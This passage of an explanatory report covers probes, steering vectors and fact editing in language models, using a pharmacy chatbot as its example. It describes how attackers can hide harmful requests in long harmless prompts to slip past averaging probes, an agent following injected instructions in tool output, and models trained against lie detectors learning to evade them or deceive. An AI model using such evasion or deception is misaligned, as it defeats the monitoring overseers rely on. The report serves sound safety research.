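| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are right, or about 27%. In general, if r is the share of statements that are false, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

rT ÷ (rT + (1 − r)F)

With the same probe and an error rate of 20%, 82% of alarms would be right.

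A probe can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. A pharmacist who reviewed the 670 flagged statements would find 180 errors, compared with about 13 in 670 statements picked at random. The error rate is 2% across all statements, but about 0.2% among those the probe doesn't flag. If the software blocked every flagged statement, parents would lose 490 correct ones.

### Flagging invented facts

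In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes for long answers, which often mix true and false claims. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, because a program can match each one to specific tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled the entities in the models' answers as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

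The probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Using the highest score helps because an error may be in only one token, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.87. The best rival method, which estimates uncertainty from how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers, had an AUC of 0.71. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of supported entities, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented ones. A stronger version, which also trains small additions to the model's layers, caught 72%. Both did almost as well on medical questions that were not in their training data. But at the pharmacy's 2% error rate, a probe with a true positive rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 10% would produce 144 correct alarms and 980 false alarms in 10,000 statements.

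The stronger version can also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited these changes by penalising differences from the original model's output, which slightly reduced accuracy. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

Obeso and colleagues then used a probe to interrupt the model and replace risky answers with "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those attempts right. The probe raised the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers concluded that the method was not reliable enough for production.

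They also warn that many errors are wrong relationships between real things. In the pharmacy's 10 ml answer, for example, the syrup exists and 10 ml is a real dose, but for an older child. A probe trained to detect invented entities may miss this kind of error.

### How far the results carry over

The performance of hallucination detectors varies considerably between tasks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. On Llama-3.1-8B, one well-known type of probe had an average AUC of 0.81 on question answering, 0.93 on calling software tools, and 0.67 on summaries. The best probes generally outperformed other methods, but using activations did not always improve results. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that used internal states averaged 0.659, slightly below the 0.665 average for those that used only the model's output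 probabilities.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion weights. In every model with more than 410 million, simple measures of output confidence detected hallucinations better than linear probes did, by up to 0.157 AUC. Obeso and colleagues' results were more favourable to probes, and part of the difference may come from the models and tasks. Even in their results, output uncertainty beat the linear probe on short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, although the stronger probe beat both.

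Unlike output confidence, a probe can flag a likely error before the model has written anything. *Detection Without Correction* found a statistically significant signal this early in only two of the seven models. It also found that a probe that detects errors cannot necessarily be used to fix them, since pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven.

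### What a probe means by "false"

A probe reads only a model's activations, so it can't detect a false statement unless they differ from those behind a true one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something it learned. For example, models often learn a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago. They can use it to answer correctly that Obama studied there or wrongly that he was born there, and the internal process is much the same in both cases.

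To test this, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject of a question and measured how much its output changed. If a wrong answer depended on the subject at least as strongly as the average correct answer did, they classed it as an associated hallucination. They called the other wrong answers unassociated, such as a plausible birthplace that a model might give for an obscure person it has no information about.

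On LLaMA-3-8B, probes separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but associated hallucinations with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.69. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of all wrong answers, and almost 30% of wrong answers about the best-known group of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views.

This matters for a pharmacy because parents mostly ask about common medicines. If the model strongly associates the fever syrup with 10 ml, its activations may look like those behind a correct answer even if that dose is wrong. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding outside checks, such as retrieving a reliable source. For the pharmacy, that would mean comparing the dose with the leaflet.

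Models can also give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the right information. *HACK* (2025) studied hallucinations in which the model had the right information and found that 9% to 43% of them occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

A probe may also need training examples of each kind of falsehood it is meant to detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. Probes trained on other kinds of statement failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. One probe had an AUC of 0.28 on a kind it wasn't trained on, meaning that it usually rated false statements as more truthful than true ones. A probe trained on all the kinds together performed well on each of them. The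 model therefore represents something common to these falsehoods, but a probe trained on too narrow a set of examples can miss it.

### Google's probes for harmful requests

A probe can detect harm by examining what the user is asking for. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. A request to explain a famous data breach, for instance, is usually harmless.

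The team kept false alarms on ordinary prompts very low by choosing thresholds that weighted the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. The simplest probe, which averaged the scores of all tokens, failed almost completely on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +3, and the attacker hides it in 900,000 tokens of harmless code that each score −1. The average is almost exactly −1, so the probe raises no alarm.

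The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, a run inside the harmful request still scores +3. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model that the team instructed to read and classify each prompt.

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
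| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The selected probe handled long prompts well although it was trained only on short ones. However, using the highest score risks false alarms on longer prompts, which have more chances to trigger one. One variant caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

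Attacks spread over several messages remained a problem even though the training data included examples of them. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Probes and language models work well together. In one arrangement, a probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain 8%. The combination had a lower measured error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Flash. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, suggests one reason. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. The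 probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so the combination needs a good second stage to clear them.

### Monitoring long tasks

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and a harmless request can turn into a harmful one along the way. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, published by the AI company Reflection AI in November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained a probe that keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each token's score also reflects what came before. They labelled each short chunk of a conversation separately, which teaches the probe to tell a harmful request from a model's refusal of it.

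The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Running the probe on one extra processor slowed the company's large model, Beam, by only 0.6%. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

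The result reverses the usual finding that probes are less accurate than language models, but it has two limits. A language model produced all the training labels and left out chunks on which its own judgements conflicted, so the probe could have learned any systematic mistakes the model made. The attacks were also replayed, so the attackers could not change tactics in response to the probe.

Repeated checks also multiply false alarms. If a probe has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each safe step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

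1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. Alfano and colleagues avoid much of this problem by setting the threshold on whole conversations.

Gao shows that a probe with a high AUC can still miss unsafe behavior at a strict threshold. In one experiment, an agent read a tool's output that contained hidden malicious instructions, and a probe had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Each case included ten attempts. The probe had an AUC of 0.922, but with a threshold meant to cause false alarms in no more than 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. AUC averages over all thresholds, including lenient ones that no operator would choose. A few safe attempts with very high scores can push a strict threshold above the scores of all the unsafe ones.

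False alarms can also exceed the intended rate. In the same test, two other detectors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant for 10%. Gao's sample was small, and detectors that combined activations with visible text did better on two other benchmarks, catching 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% false-alarm setting. If a supplier reports only an AUC, the pharmacy therefore learns little about how many errors the alarm will catch.

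### Probes as training rewards

A developer can also use a probe's scores to train the model to make fewer errors. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in February 2026 with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google. The training used reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Rewarding factual accuracy is normally expensive because someone has to check every claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of that checking with probes.

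1. Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the factual claims in the answers and checked them by searching the web.
2. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether each was false.
3. When the second probe raised an alarm, Gemma had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and write a response.
4. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, scored the response. Gemma itself judged whether the response was readable and on topic, and the reward was the product of these scores.
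5. The algorithm updated Gemma's weights over 360 rounds.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 rounds cost about $3,800. The researchers estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of the reduction depended on keeping the probes running after training. Of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, training alone removed about 10. Inserting corrections into an answer made the rest of it more accurate, which removed another 35, and Gemma removed about 13 by correcting or retracting false claims. For these results, the system wrote 32 possible responses to each alarm and used the probes to choose one. The original Gemma, without the extra training, hallucinated about 31% less when given the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

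The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were correct. Gemma corrected 22% of the caught hallucinations, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%. A smaller share of flags would probably be correct for the pharmacy if false statements were rarer there.

Prasad and colleagues checked the trained model for side effects. Without inserted corrections, it made almost as many claims per answer as the original, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. Its results on standard benchmarks were similar, except for a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on a broad test of knowledge. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final answers, so any systematic mistake it made could affect both, although the team also checked examples by hand.

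### The dispute over training against a detector

Training a model to satisfy a detector may teach it to avoid detection. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name already common among AI safety researchers. In the classic case, a developer penalises signs of bad reasoning in a model, and the model learns to reason in the same way without producing the signs. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* found that training with a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

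If the supplier trained the pharmacy's chatbot to avoid setting off the only probe for wrong doses, a drop in alarms could mean that the chatbot was making fewer errors or that the probe was no longer detecting them. Critics therefore want developers to use interpretability tools only for testing models, not for training them.

Goodfire replied that it applied the reward probes to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed the trained model's text. The trained model therefore could not earn a higher reward by changing its activations without changing what it wrote. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, adds that the training algorithm received only the probes' scores, with no information about how to alter activations to raise them. Goodfire also found that the probes worked about equally well on the trained model and the frozen copy, and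 concluded that changing the model's behaviour had been easier than changing its representations.

The model could still have learned to write text that misled the probes. Gemini's web-based checks showed fewer false claims after training, which is evidence against this. The comparison between the trained model and the frozen copy is weaker evidence because it came from a single run. Prasad and colleagues say the result could plausibly change with more training.

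*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, another forum post, defends this kind of research. Its author worries more about retraining the probe at regular intervals than about keeping it frozen, because each round of retraining pushes the model further towards activations that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, a developer can probably train a new one afterwards, although the author says nobody yet knows whether this will work. The author also questions how much this research puts at risk, since interpretability has not yet been proven as a way to test models.

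Commenters on the post disagreed. One expected reinforcement learning to be more dangerous than training directly through a probe, because the model might learn a form of evasion that works against many probes. The post's author replied that developers had already used reward models that are essentially probes on the last layer, apparently without serious damage to interpretability. He or she added that only research could settle how easily a probe breaks. Another commenter objected that companies should have to show that a method does not hide bad behaviour, but will assume a profitable one is safe until someone shows otherwise.

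A supplier that trains a chatbot in this way can still test it by comparing a sample of its answers with the leaflet. That comparison uses only the text, so it would reveal wrong doses even if the model's activations no longer did.

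## Steering a model while it runs

A steering vector, unlike a probe, changes the model's activations, so it can change what the model writes. Steering needs no retraining, and a developer can make a vector from as few as 50 examples.

### Making and applying a steering vector

Barez and colleagues illustrate the method with a medical assistant that gives in to its patients. A patient writes that they passed out at home for a few seconds that morning, and the assistant rightly suggests going to the hospital. When the patient objects that it was probably just stress, the assistant agrees. A developer could steer the assistant to stand by its advice as follows.

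1. The developer writes pairs of contrasting texts. One text in each pair expresses the desired behaviour, such as maintaining an assessment despite pushback. The other expresses the undesired behaviour, such as changing a correct answer to please the user.
2. The model processes each text, and the software saves the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the last token.
3. The software subtracts the average activation for the undesired texts from the average for the desired ones. The result is the steering vector v.
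4. When the assistant talks to patients, the software adds v to the residual stream at the same layer for every token the assistant writes.

In symbols, with h for the activation and α for the strength of the steering:

v = average(h for desired texts) − average(h for undesired texts)

h′ = h + αv

Suppose each activation has two numbers and there are two pairs of texts. The desired texts produce (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). The undesired ones produce (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 1). If the activation is (2, 2) when the patient objects, steering with α = 1 changes it to (5, 3). The later layers use the new values, and the assistant becomes more likely to repeat its advice.

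Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair, such as the topic, but keeps any consistent difference. If the desired texts were all more formal, the vector would also make the chatbot more formal. The vector would not add medical knowledge. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommended 10 ml and the parent objected that the leaflet says 5 ml, a vector for firmness could make the chatbot insist on the wrong dose.

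Even when steering works, it doesn't explain the mechanism behind the behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that the steering vector may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

### Choosing the strength

If α is too small, the behaviour doesn't change. If it is too large, the model writes badly or stops responding to the question. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the effect of α in a simplified model and tested their predictions on eleven language models. Near zero, steering increases the model's average error in predicting text by about

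cα²

where c is never negative. If α = 0.5 increases the error by 0.01, α = 1 increases it by about 0.04. The researchers measured this U-shaped curve on a million tokens of web text and concluded that steering always harms general performance. A steered assistant may still get better at its own task, since the measure covers ordinary text of all kinds.

At extreme strengths, the prompt no longer matters. The term αv grows with α while the contributions of the other layers stay bounded, and the final normalisation step rescales the total. In the two-number example, α = 100 turns (2, 2) into (302, 102) and (−4, 6), an activation from a different prompt, into (296, 106). Rescaled to length 1, these are about (0.95, 0.32) and (0.94, 0.34), so the difference between the prompts almost disappears. With α = 200, a vector for joy made words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" the most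 likely continuations. A medical assistant steered that strongly would respond in the same way to a fainting patient and one with a cough.

Developers therefore search for a value in between. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers and had a language model score the outputs. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, they kept the one that expressed the desired trait most strongly, then refined its strength in steps of 0.1. The best strength also depends on the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues show, so a fixed value will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

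### What steering costs

One way to reduce the damage is to steer only the tokens that need it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with uniform steering on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers gave each model a role in which it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a program, and told it to deflect questions about the mistake. The steering was meant to make the model honest again.

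Their selective methods use a linear probe to decide which tokens to steer. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let ρ = h · u measure how far an activation points in the honest direction. One method moves every activation below a threshold m to a target value s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)u if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

If m = 0 and s = 3, a token with ρ = −2 moves by 5, while a token with ρ = 1 does not move. Another method reflects low activations across the threshold, so tokens just below it barely move.

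On Llama, uniform and selective steering both raised honesty to roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89. They differed more in their side effects. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three benchmarks of general ability, made the model repeat itself more in long conversations, and became much less effective after small changes in layer or strength. The reflecting method preserved general ability best. The target method reduced general ability when used to steer Llama for honesty, because text unrelated to honesty also fell near or below the threshold.

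The same honesty vector worked on tasks that Herbster and colleagues had not used to make it. On MASK, a standard test of honesty under pressure to lie, the target method raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, which still leaves it dishonest in almost one case in five. In a game where two hidden impostors must deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95%.

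### Steering compared with written instructions

A developer could instead instruct the assistant not to drop correct advice. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such prompts with steering and further training across 500 concepts, using two small Gemma 2 models. Each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is 1.5 for scores of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any score is zero.

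| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of further training that adds small changes to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to both detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Mean difference of activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts, with an average AUC of 0.940, but among the worst for steering. With every method, stronger steering also made the model follow requests less well.

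Later work is more favourable to steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled sparse autoencoder features more carefully and came close to LoRA on the same benchmark, although LoRA had scored below written instructions. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), steering beat instructions on most of seven question types, though strong steering harmed fluency and format. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance in earlier studies to the choice of layer and the examples used to make the vectors.

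Steering can also help where instructions fail. Models may follow instructions less well in long conversations, and a user's prompt can override those instructions. The supplier can combine the two methods, but *AxBench* is a good reason to test a plain instruction before paying for anything more complicated.

### When the average hides failures

Early studies mostly reported the average effect of steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined its effect on individual inputs from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. They steered each model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much its preference for the desired answer rose with each unit of strength. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

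Steering can make a model worse on many questions even when its average effect is positive. For example, if the preference rises by 1.5 on 60 questions and falls by 1 on the other 40, it rises by 0.5 on average.

Some of the variation came from irrelevant details. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, yet some vectors worked better when it was A and others when it was B. When they added instructions to the prompts, vectors that had worked well usually still did, but the average effect was smaller. The vectors worked best when the model already behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is a drawback because developers often use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

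These models are now old, but later work helps explain the failures. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions with Llama-2-7b and found that steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average, (3, 0), is close to both. If the differences are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1), which is close to neither. A supplier can check how well the differences agree before using a vector, but good agreement makes success more likely without guaranteeing it.

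### New tasks and combined vectors

Subbiah and colleagues made vectors for 36 writing styles on two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest styles to produce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors that worked on short questions had much less effect on summaries or emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the styles and made the text less coherent with every method the researchers tried. A pharmacy that wants its chatbot to be cautious, firm and easy to understand could face the same problem, although the study was about style, not medical accuracy.

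Directions can also fail on new kinds of examples when researchers use them only for detection. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features and linear probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in Gemma 2. The best features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90% on the kind of question used to select them, but their accuracy on other kinds varied widely. Some features did work on some of the new questions, but the usual search missed them. This is only indirect evidence about steering, but it suggests that a direction found in one set of examples may represent a narrower concept than the one it is named for.

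### Choosing a feature that will steer

Developers can also steer a model by strengthening or suppressing a single feature, but features that look alike can have different effects. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that were both active on the word "green". When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second feature was connected to later features for numerical colour codes. When researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

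The team then tested whether such connections could predict which features would steer. It collected ten groups of three to five similar features, of which only one in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. The score was

(rank of the correct feature − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. When Opus saw only the passages on which each feature was most active, it scored 0.457, little better than chance. Adding the words that each feature promoted and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate. For now, a developer still has to try a feature to find out whether it steers.

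### Failure without an error message

A steering vector can fail without causing an error, because it can be added to any activation and the model can write a fluent answer whether or not its behaviour has changed. Suppose the medical assistant's developer tested steering only on patients who objected bluntly. If a patient instead writes that a friend who is a nurse isn't worried, the assistant might give in, even though the system's records show that steering was on.

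Barez and colleagues give the example of a vector that reduces toxic language on standard tests but fails on new slang or in other languages. A vector can also start to damage the model's answers. Retraining the model may alter the activations that the vector relies on, but Herbster and colleagues found that a vector from the original Llama still restored honesty after further training had made the model less honest.

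A developer has to check the model's behaviour to notice a failure. One way is to rerun a sample of real conversations with and without steering and compare the answers. Barez and colleagues recommend monitoring performance on live data, adding safeguards that don't depend on the vector, and switching to cautious responses when something fails. The pharmacy's chatbot, for example, could refer every question about doses to a pharmacist.

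Some methods can flag inputs on which steering may be unreliable. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of image classifiers, steered the model only when a sparse autoencoder reconstructed an image's activation with low error. The study reported accuracy alongside the share of images steered. A similar check could prevent some harmful steering in a chatbot, but the questions it skipped would need another safeguard.

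### What a supplier can promise

A supplier can promise a measured average change on a stated test set. For the medical assistant, the statement might read, "In 500 test conversations where a patient objected to correct advice, the assistant dropped the advice 150 times without steering and 60 times with it." The supplier should also report the effect on general ability and give the model version, layer and steering strength, since changing any of these settings could change the result.

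Even this statement doesn't show whether steering caused new failures. Steering may have corrected 100 of the original 150 failures and caused 10 new ones, which also gives a total of 60. Reporting both numbers would show that some patients received worse advice because of the steering.

The result does not guarantee any single output, because steering changes token probabilities without reducing the probability of a wrong answer to zero. If the assistant kept failing at the rate in the test, it would drop correct advice in about 120 of every 1,000 such conversations, and the supplier could not predict which patients would be affected.

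## Editing facts and removing knowledge

A supplier can change a chatbot's weights instead of steering it while it runs. The supplier might use a knowledge edit to correct the syrup's dose, or unlearning to remove a whole subject that a pharmacy's chatbot should not discuss. Either way, the supplier needs to know whether the change worked, whether it damaged anything else and whether it will last.

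### A layer as a memory

Researchers who edit models usually divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". They then treat part of each layer as a memory that links subjects to what the model has learned about them. An MLP contains two matrices of weights. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the residual stream into a list of numbers known as a key, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v, which the layer adds to the residual stream:

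Wk = v

This memory uses one matrix for all keys, so changing one number in the matrix can affect many facts. An edit has to give one key a new value while changing the values of other keys as little as possible.

### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

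1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the software saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. The last run repeats the corrupted one, except that the software restores one saved activation.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the last run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the noise reduces the probability from 0.92 to 0.01 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.41, the effect is 0.40.

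Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

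### Writing a new fact

To test this idea, the team built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes W in one middle layer.

1. The software runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys. The average is k*.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages values that change the model's general idea of what the subject is.
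3. It replaces W with a new matrix W′:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula makes W′k* exactly equal to v* using the change to W that has the smallest total squared effect on the keys in that sample.

Suppose keys and values contain only two numbers, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every key as it is. The syrup's key is k* = (1, 0), and its new value should be v* = (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edit has these effects:

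| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever syrup | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Sugar-free version | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |
| Bandage | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The value for any key k changes by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, a measure of how much k overlaps with the edited key. The bandage has no overlap, so its value stays the same. The sugar-free version has an overlap of 0.8, so it receives 80% of the change. If the two products have different strengths, correcting one dose could make the other wrong. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, so many more subjects can have little overlap with each other, but Meng and colleagues note that related subjects are the most likely to be affected.

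### Three basic tests

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They used false statements because a model might already know a true one, which would make the edit look successful even if it had done nothing. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the false answer becomes more probable than the true one after the edit. The paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score, a test of locality, is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the false one.

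For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the scores were:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary further training on the new fact | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Further training with limits on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

ROME was the only one of these methods to do well on all three tests. After the Curie edit, some rival methods also caused the model to call the physicist Robert Millikan a medical scientist, while ROME left his field unchanged. However, the ROME-edited model also wrote that Curie invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will make up plausible facts that are probably false. They presented ROME as a way to study how models store knowledge, and advised against using language models as an authoritative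 source of facts in critical settings.

### Tracing does not show where to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores its facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best on each fact at the layers where tracing finds the largest effect for that fact.

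Hase and colleagues did not find that edits worked better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Meng and colleagues had found that edits worked best in the middle layers identified by tracing, but they compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared results fact by fact.

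Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task that closely resembled tracing. On that task, tracing results did predict editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the analyst has found where the model stored the fact. Tracing located many of GPT-J's facts outside layers 4 to 9, yet ROME could override them by editing within that range. The supplier could likewise correct the syrup's dose while the old figure of 10 ml remains stored elsewhere in the weights.

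### Many edits at once

A new edition of a medicines guide could change hundreds of doses. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), by largely the same team as ROME, introduced MEMIT, which can edit about 100 times as many facts as earlier methods. It spreads the changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer's matrix as

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

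where the columns of K are the keys to edit and the columns of M are their new values. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT finds a compromise between adding new facts and preserving old ones. In the two-number example, this formula moves the syrup's value only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and also halves the spillover to the sugar-free version.

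Developers using MEMIT still have to edit a fact and its reverse separately, because an edit to "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not update "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

Repeated edits cause further damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit up to 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one at a time. The neighbourhood score fell continuously as edits accumulated. Later edits also made the model forget earlier ones, almost three times as often with ROME as with MEMIT. A supplier that corrects doses as complaints come in therefore has to test its earlier corrections again as well as the new one.

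### Protecting a chosen set of facts

AlphaEdit prevents some of this damage by design. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys they want to protect in a matrix K₀ and calculate a projection matrix P. Multiplying a change Δ by P removes every part of it that would affect those keys, so ΔPK₀ = 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer then gives exactly the same values for all the protected keys, whatever the new fact is.

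In the example, suppose the supplier protects the sugar-free version. Only one change to W gives the syrup its new value and leaves the sugar-free version alone:

| Subject | Value before | Value after ROME | Value after the protected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever syrup | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
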